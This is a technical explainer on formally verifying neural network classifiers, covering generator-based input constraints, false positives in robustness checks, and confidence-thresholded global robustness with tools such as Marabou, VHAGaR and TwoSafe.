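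They argue that if a property has counterexamples only when the generator is left out, those counterexamples are probably invalid. Their test on a drone controller shows why this inference is risky. An attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, of six with an autoencoder, and of two with a *generative adversarial network*, a generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. For at least four properties, the attack succeeded with one generator and failed with the other. A counterexample may be missing because the generator cannot produce it or because the attack failed to find it.

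### When does a generator save work?

Replacing 784 pixels with two decoder inputs makes it much easier to split the input set. If the verifier cuts the range of each input into ten parts, two inputs give 100 cases and five give 100,000. With 512 inputs there are 10^512 cases, which is too many to check.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark with five such inputs. One sets the distance to a vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A generator network draws the camera image from these inputs, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate matches the requested distance. A proof does not show that the vehicle in the image appears at that distance.

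The verifier must also analyze the generator's layers. The generator's input set covers almost everything it can produce, rather than a small ball, so many of its neurons are likely to be unstable. The resulting errors in the bounds then pass into the classifier.

A verifier can also lose the relation that the generator was meant to supply, as it can with the diagonal strip described earlier. If it passes on only the separate ranges of x1 and x2, it computes its bound over the full box and gets a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin instead of 1.

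Tracking how both coordinates depend on t avoids this problem, but for images, linear relations are not always enough. Most fast methods enclose the possible images in a *convex* shape, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The midpoint of a shoe image and its mirror image shows two overlapping shoes, so even the tightest convex shape includes images that the generator would never produce. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) reports that convex methods could not prove meaningful bounds for images lying between two others in a generator's input space. The paper's own method uses non-convex shapes and handled networks of nearly 100,000 neurons.

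In Toledo and colleagues' main experiment, the decoder had little effect on the time needed to find counterexamples. But they had limited the decoder to one hidden layer of 24 neurons so that every verifier could run it. The verifiers did not scale to the larger generators or to the drone controller, which has over 475,000 neurons, so they used only attacks on those. The evidence that generators help with proofs therefore comes from a very small generator.

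### Choosing how typical the inputs should be

A decoder's box of inputs has no simple relation to how probable each image is. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) instead uses a *flow model*, a generator that can also be run backwards, so every input x corresponds to exactly one z. Its design lets the user ask for a proof over, for example, the most typical 90% of inputs.

It starts with a distribution of z whose density depends only on the sum of absolute values |z1| + |z2| + … and falls as that sum grows. The most probable region is then the set where the sum is at most some radius r. For two coordinates with density proportional to e^(−|z1|−|z2|), the share of the distribution inside is

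1 − (1 + r)·e^(−r)

which reaches 90% at r = 3.89. The region is a diamond with straight edges, so a verifier for linear conditions can use it directly.

The generator must also stretch volume by the same factor everywhere. Otherwise, it could spread out a probable region and squeeze an improbable one, and the most probable values of z might not map to the most probable inputs. With a constant factor, the diamond maps exactly to the most probable 90% of inputs. The generator is piecewise linear, so verifiers such as Marabou can analyse it.

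Abu Zaid and colleagues illustrate the effect with a digit classifier that should be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. The verifier returned images of noise as counterexamples when it ran without the flow model, but returned counterexamples from the region of typical digits once the flow model was added.

But the 90% refers to the model's distribution, which may differ from the distribution of images the system receives in use. A flow model also needs as many inputs as the image has pixels, because it has to be invertible. It lets the user control which images the proof covers, but it doesn't shrink the search space as a decoder does.

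### Accepting more than one label

A counterexample may also be misleading because the network's new answer is reasonable. α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network called it a 6, and the altered image does look like a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call such cases false positives and try to measure how often they occur.

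They used other classifiers to judge the counterexamples. On MNIST, a label counted as reasonable if at least three of nine classifiers predicted it, and on CIFAR-10 if at least four of thirteen did. They report false-positive rates of 6.9% on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10. Each figure matches the result for a single network and value of ε, but the counts for all their tests give 5.7% and 3.4%.

They then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, while 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. This makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The classifiers had therefore missed more than half of the false positives. On CIFAR-10, hand-checking gave a false-positive rate of 5.7%.

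Afzal and colleagues also changed the property and ran the verifier again. If E(x̂) is the set of labels that the other classifiers consider reasonable for the original image x̂, the new property is:

for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) is in E(x̂)

The postcondition is weaker, but the precondition is the same ε-ball as before, so the verifier still searches over unrealistic images. The table shows the results for the same MNIST network, with both kinds of counterexample judged by hand.

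| Result | Original label required | Any reasonable label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 79 | 22 |
| Real errors | 616 | 660 |
| Proved | 294 | 307 |
| Timeouts | 4 | 4 |

The false-positive rate fell to 3.2%. Judging from the totals, 13 of the 57 false positives that disappeared were replaced by proofs and 44 by real errors that the false alarms had hidden in the same ball. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the standard property can prevent a verifier from declaring a trustworthy network trustworthy. Their results support this, but only for about 1% of the images.

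The new property can also be too lenient. It allows every label in E(x̂) throughout the ball, even at points where the image clearly shows just one of them. If E(x̂) contains every label, any network passes. The small network with the third class C, whose logit is always −3, shows a less extreme case. If both A and B count as reasonable, the property holds on the full ball because C never wins, but the network still outputs B at the drifted sensor reading (−0.1, 0.5).

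A network might reasonably give an ambiguous image a score of 0.45 for label 0 and 0.45 for label 6. Neither score reaches the threshold of 0.52, so ACR fails for both labels, although their scores add up to 0.9. A version of ACR for several labels would have to apply the threshold to their total.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Realistic input sets suit accidental disturbances. A proof over a full ε-ball often fails on a speckled input that the system will never receive. Such a counterexample gives an engineer little to repair, so a realistic one is more useful.

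In security settings, an attacker need not choose realistic inputs. Flinkow and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as resembling the training data but falling outside the learnt distribution, and a good generator leaves these inputs out. In the small network, an attacker who can set both coordinates can choose (0, 0.3), which is off the line of real inputs and scores 0.55. The proof of ACR at 0.6 applies only along the line, so it does not cover this input.

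The ε-ball is also an assumption about the attacker, who doesn't have to stay within ε. The right set of inputs to verify depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can edit an image file can set every pixel, so the full ball is a better choice than a generator's outputs. An attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign changes only part of the image, but by far more than a typical ε. A generator trained on clean signs is also unlikely to produce an image with the sticker, so neither set covers this attack.

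An attacker on a text classifier can submit only sentences, not embeddings, so points in a ball that correspond to no sentence are harmless. This favours fitted boxes. But the attacker also chooses the wording. In the best result for robot questions, 78% of the generated variations lay outside the proved boxes, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier gets wrong. Average coverage is therefore a poor measure of security.

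A run-time check can answer much of the objection. If the system rejects every input outside the proved set, an attacker who leaves the set can only trigger rejections. The check is easy with fitted boxes but hard with a decoder, because the system must determine whether any z produces the image. A flow model can be run backwards, so the system can compute z and check whether the sum of its absolute values is at most r. But with a 90% region, the system rejects one ordinary input in ten, even if the model of the data is perfect.

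## What happens when the constraint is a confidence threshold?

Most input constraints refer only to the input's values. A precondition can also refer to the network's output, for example by covering only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. *Confidence* here means the softmax score of the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. With such a precondition, a verifier can prove a claim about a whole input space instead of the ball around one input.

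### Robustness without a reference input

CR and ACR are defined at one given input. *Global robustness* instead requires every pair of nearby inputs to get the same class:

for all x and y in the input set, if |x − y| ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(y)

A counterexample is now a pair of inputs. As *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out, a single run of the network is not enough to find a violation.

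No useful classifier has this property on a connected input set, such as a box. Suppose the network gives two inputs in the box different classes, and divide the straight line between them into steps no longer than ε. The class must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. This works for every ε above 0, so only a network that gives the same class everywhere can pass.

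In the small network, B never has the strictly highest logit while both inputs lie in [0, 1]. A decision boundary appears if x1 ranges from −1 to 1, as a drifting sensor reading might, and x2 from 0 to 1. The network then classifies (−0.05, 0.5) as A, where A's logit is 0.1, and (−0.07, 0.5) as B, where A's logit is −0.1. This pair violates global robustness for any ε of 0.02 or more, and closer pairs violate it for smaller values.

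One solution is to let the network abstain near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* does this by adding an extra output. Two answers then count as agreeing if they are the same or either is an abstention. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes the effect as a margin at least ε wide between the regions of different classes.

The network only has to test each input for a radius of ε/2. If x and y are within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. If the network answers at both x and y, the test guarantees that the midpoint has the same class as each of them, so x and y must have the same class. For the small network and ε = 0.05, the test requires a lead of more than 12 · 0.025 = 0.3.

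The guarantee depends on the constants that bound how fast the logits can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) warns that the original method for computing them is not guaranteed to be sound, and replaces it with a verified program that runs after training.

### The threshold as a premise

Athavale and colleagues left the network as it was and narrowed the claim in 2024. Their *confidence-based global robustness* covers a pair only if the network is confident about one of the two inputs:

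for all x and y in the input set, if |x − y| ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above κ, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(y)

At a boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so the confidence there is at most 0.5. An input with confidence well above 0.5 should lie some distance from any boundary, and the verifier has to prove that this distance is always more than ε.

For the small network and ε = 0.05, the logit of A can change by at most 12 · 0.05 = 0.6 between x and y. If one class leads by more than 0.6 at x, it still leads at y. A lead of 0.6 corresponds to a confidence of 0.646, so the claim holds for κ = 0.646 and above. It fails at κ = 0.6, because the network classifies (−0.01, 0.54) as A with a confidence of 0.641 but classifies (−0.06, 0.49) as B.

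In ACR, the threshold η is part of the postcondition, so raising it makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. In global robustness, κ is part of the precondition, so raising it makes the claim weaker and usually easier to prove. With ε = 0.05, the lowest score for A in the ball around (0.05, 0.5) is 0.622. ACR therefore holds there only for η up to 0.622, while the global claim holds only for κ of at least 0.646. A proof at a threshold of 0.99 would be a strong result for ACR, but for global robustness it may cover very few inputs.

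### Two copies of the network

The 2024 method joins two copies of the network into one larger network and gives each copy its own input, so that an ordinary verifier can check a pair of inputs. Marabou then searches for two inputs within ε of each other such that the first copy classifies its input with confidence above κ and the second copy assigns its input a different class.

In place of softmax, Athavale and colleagues gave Marabou a cautious estimate of the confidence. For n classes, it is the S-shaped *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), with a equal to the winner's lead minus ln(n − 1), and 35 straight segments stand in for the curve. The estimate can fall short of the true confidence by at most

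(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus twice the error of the segments, which was at most 0.005. The main term is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To prove the claim for a threshold κ, the verifier has to prove it for the estimated confidence at κ minus this error.

The soundness proof also requires the estimated confidence to be above 0.5, because otherwise the winning class could differ between the real and the approximated network. With five classes, this rules out any κ below about 0.84. With ten classes, the main term alone is 0.5, so κ would have to be above 1. The paper gives two to five classes as the method's practical limit.

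A user usually wants the lowest κ that can be proved. The method finds it by binary search, trying 0.5 first, then 0.75 if that fails, and continuing until it has κ to the nearest 0.05. For a network that rates loan applicants in the German Credit dataset, the search took 45 seconds and returned 0.75.

The same definition can express fairness if the pairs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and are otherwise similar. For a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Marabou took almost three hours to prove fairness with respect to ethnicity at κ = 0.999. It also returned a pair that the network treated differently with a true confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969, and its fairness at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remains undecided.

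Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoided softmax by measuring confidence as the gap between the predicted class's logit and the next highest. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the most confident input whose class a perturbation can change. Any such input gives a lower bound on the threshold needed, and the solver's bounds give an upper bound, above which the network is proved robust. VHAGaR was about 131 times faster than Marabou and handled networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. It also covers perturbations such as brightening or rotating an image.

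### Requiring confidence at both inputs

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the 2024 property *asymmetric*, because it requires confidence at only one input. They argue that it is often too strict. Suppose a network recognises a dog with a confidence of 95%, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60%. The asymmetric property counts this as a violation, even if the system rejects every answer below 80%. Their *symmetric* property covers a pair only if the confidence is above κ at both inputs:

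for all x and y in the input set, if |x − y| ≤ ε and the confidence is above κ at x and at y, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(y)

A network that satisfies the asymmetric property at some κ also satisfies the symmetric one at that κ and every higher one, but the converse doesn't hold. In the small network with ε = 0.05, two inputs with different classes have leads that add up to at most 0.6, so they cannot both have a lead above 0.3. The symmetric property therefore holds at confidence thresholds of 0.574 and above, where 0.574 corresponds to the lead of 0.3 that the abstaining network needed.

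| Lowest κ at which the claim holds | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence condition | none | none |
| Asymmetric | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Symmetric | 0.574 | 0.731 |

### Following the difference between two runs

Checking the two copies separately ignores how close their inputs are. In the small network, the logit of A ranges from −1 to 11.6 over the whole input set. Computing this range for each copy and subtracting shows only that the two logits differ by at most 12.6. But the inputs differ by at most 0.05 in each coordinate, and the outputs of two copies of a ReLU never differ by more than their inputs do. Tracking the difference through the network therefore gives a bound of 10 · 0.05 + 2 · 0.05 = 0.6.

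The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, therefore computes three sets at once: the values in the first run, the values in the second, and the difference between them. It describes them as zonotopes, as Koller and colleagues do, so the three sets can share variables. For x1 and its counterpart y1 in the second run, with ε = 0.05, the starting sets are:

x1 = 0.975·b1 + 0.025·b2

y1 = 0.975·b1 + 0.025·b3

x1 − y1 = 0.025·b2 − 0.025·b3

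The shared variable b1 moves both inputs together across the range from −1 to 1, while b2 and b3 let each input move slightly on its own. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that these formulas describe exactly the pairs that the property covers.

At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear program to check, for every pair of different classes, whether x could be confidently in one while y is in the other. For the small network and the asymmetric property, one logit would have to lead the other by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)) at x and have no lead at y. If κ is above 0.646, the two logits would have to differ by more than 0.6 at x, so no such x and y exist.

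The tool expresses confidence as a margin of at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) over every other class. This linear condition comes from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which used it to compare a network with a smaller copy of itself. Every input with confidence of at least κ meets the condition, but so do some inputs with lower confidence. It therefore could not prove a score threshold for ACR, but it works as a premise because a proof that covers extra inputs still covers the required ones. With five classes, the extra inputs have confidences as low as 0.96 for κ = 0.99 and 0.27 for κ = 0.6, so a low threshold can make the verifier prove much more than the user asked for.

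If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of b1. This gives one case with x1 from −1 to 0.025 and another with x1 from −0.025 to 1, which overlap just enough to keep every pair. Cutting the input set at x1 = 0 and checking each half separately would be unsound, because it would miss pairs such as −0.01 and 0.01.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem, but by neuron. It treats separately the cases where a neuron's input is larger in the first run and where it is larger in the second. On 817 problems, this worked better than fixing the sign of a neuron's input in one run. The property it verifies has no confidence premise, since it only limits how far an output may move between nearby inputs. That suits a controller whose output is a number, such as a car's acceleration, because there are no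 class boundaries.

### From 15 ReLUs to 500

Athavale and colleagues report that the networks in the 2024 experiments had at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe verified a network with 500. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. The lowest threshold tried was 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
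| Bar exam results (Law) | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle physics (LHC) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method proved only the Law results. On the LHC and ACAS Xu networks it either ran out of time or returned false counterexamples, and on HAR it ran out of memory.

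Counting ReLUs somewhat overstates the progress. The HAR network was the largest, but it was also one of the easiest to verify, with proofs that took seconds and needed no splits. It was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to help verification. Verifying the ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, sometimes took almost two hours. VHAGaR had also handled larger networks in 2024, so the growth from 15 to 500 ReLUs applies only to confidence measured by softmax.

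Raising the confidence threshold κ greatly reduced the work of verification on ACAS Xu. For the symmetric property, raising κ from 0.6 to 0.99 cut the number of splits from 168,798 to 2,838 and the time from 6,914 seconds to 146.

The symmetric property is weaker, but TwoSafe did not always prove it faster. On the LHC network with κ = 0.9, TwoSafe took 38 seconds for the symmetric property and 0.7 seconds for the asymmetric one. A user who needs only the symmetric property can therefore try the asymmetric one first, since a proof of the asymmetric property also proves the symmetric one.

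On HAR with ε = 0.01, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property at κ = 0.6. The counterexample is a pair of inputs whose sensor readings differ by at most 1/200 of their range, yet the network gives them different classes, both with confidence above 0.6. TwoSafe reached no verdict at κ = 0.7 or 0.8.

### Thresholds that no input reaches

A claim is vacuous if no input in the set reaches the required confidence, a risk Athavale and colleagues warn about. Although TwoSafe doesn't search for such inputs, it found some for every benchmark except ACAS Xu by running the network on the centres of the sets it processes.

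The ACAS Xu proofs may therefore be vacuous, including the ones behind the split counts. The number of splits could have dropped from 168,798 to 2,838 because fewer inputs reach the higher confidence threshold. It could also be that no inputs reach either threshold, and that ruling out a confidence of 0.99 takes fewer splits than ruling out 0.6 because looser bounds are enough. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because these networks were trained to reproduce a table of numerical costs for each manoeuvre, which does not push softmax scores towards 1. The proofs also cover only part of the input space, with three of the five inputs confined to narrow ranges.

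The simplest test is to run the network on a dataset and look at the highest confidence. If that is below κ, a solver can search the whole input set for an input with a large enough lead. With five classes and κ = 0.6, a lead of 1.79 guarantees the required confidence, so finding one such input shows that the asymmetric claim isn't vacuous. If no input has a lead of at least 0.405, the claim is vacuous. If the largest lead is between these values, the user can compute the softmax scores of the inputs that the solver returns.

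A proper test of the symmetric property needs a confident input from each class that matters. In the small network, the logit of A never falls below −1, so the confidence in B never exceeds 0.731. At κ = 0.74, many inputs reach the threshold, but all of them belong to A. The symmetric claim then holds for *every* ε, even one as wide as the whole input set, because no two confident inputs have different classes. This is also why the claim for ε = 0.2 in the earlier table starts to hold at 0.731.

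For each class, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare the proved threshold with the largest lead the network can reach on any input and with the largest lead in the dataset. One small MNIST network was proved robust to brightening by up to 0.25 for leads above an average of 28% of the attainable maximum. The most confident images in the dataset reached only 29%, so the proof covers hardly any real digits. Marabou's proved threshold for the same task averaged 114% of the maximum, which no input can reach. Across all of VHAGaR's experiments, the proved threshold ranged from 0.02 to 3.1 times the largest lead in the dataset, and wherever it exceeded that lead, the proof covers no image in the dataset.

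Rescaling the logits doesn't change these ratios, but it does change which inputs meet a softmax threshold. Dividing both logits of the small network by 20 changes no decision, but it lowers the highest confidence anywhere in the input set to 0.641, so every claim with κ = 0.65 becomes vacuously true. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues acknowledged that networks with low confidence can pass vacuously, but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that calibration is a separate field of research. That is a reason to calibrate a network before verifying it, but it doesn't make a proof more informative if nobody has checked whether it holds vacuously.

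A threshold can also be attainable but exclude almost all inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports that α,β-CROWN and the paper's own tool could prove some particle-physics networks equivalent only for confidences above 1 − 10^(−7), which it calls an extremely limited guarantee. With two classes, the larger logit must exceed the other by about 16 to reach that confidence.

### Confident mistakes

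Global robustness compares the network's outputs only with each other, not with the correct class. Take the drifted reading (−0.1, 0.3), whose correct class is A. The small network classifies it as B with a confidence of 0.69. This is above 0.646, so the proven asymmetric claim for ε = 0.05 covers the reading and guarantees that the network outputs B everywhere within 0.05 of it, even though B is wrong for this reading.

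ACR would fail at this input, because its threshold applies to the score of the correct class. But ACR needs a label for every input it covers, and nobody can label a whole input space. If the network classifies a test input correctly with confidence above κ, the asymmetric claim gives CR at that input without further verification. For unlabelled inputs, the claim gives only consistency, and the user has to estimate from test data how often a confident answer is right.

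### Sending uncertain cases to people

The symmetric property suits a system that acts on confident answers and passes all others to a person. It guarantees that no change within ε can turn one accepted answer into a different accepted answer. Suppose the system passes on every input for which the small network's confidence is below 0.6, and changes stay within 0.05. The symmetric property then holds, but the asymmetric one fails because of the pair (−0.01, 0.54) and (−0.06, 0.49). The system accepts A for the first input. For the second, the network answers B with a confidence of only 0.505, so a person decides.

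A claim proved for a confidence threshold κ holds for any system that uses a threshold of κ or higher, but it may fail for a system that uses a lower one. For example, a proof at 0.8 does not guarantee robustness for a system that accepts answers from 0.7, because two answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 could contradict each other.

The symmetric claim does not limit the number of reviews. A disturbance may push any confident input below the threshold, and an attacker could use this to overload the reviewers. Raising κ makes the proof easier, but if the system's threshold rises with it, people have to review more cases.

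The asymmetric property is better if low-confidence answers still have consequences. This happens when the system must act before anyone can review the case, or when reviewers see the network's answer and tend to agree with it. In the example, a reviewer who sees "B" might accept it, even though the undisturbed input would have received a confident "A".
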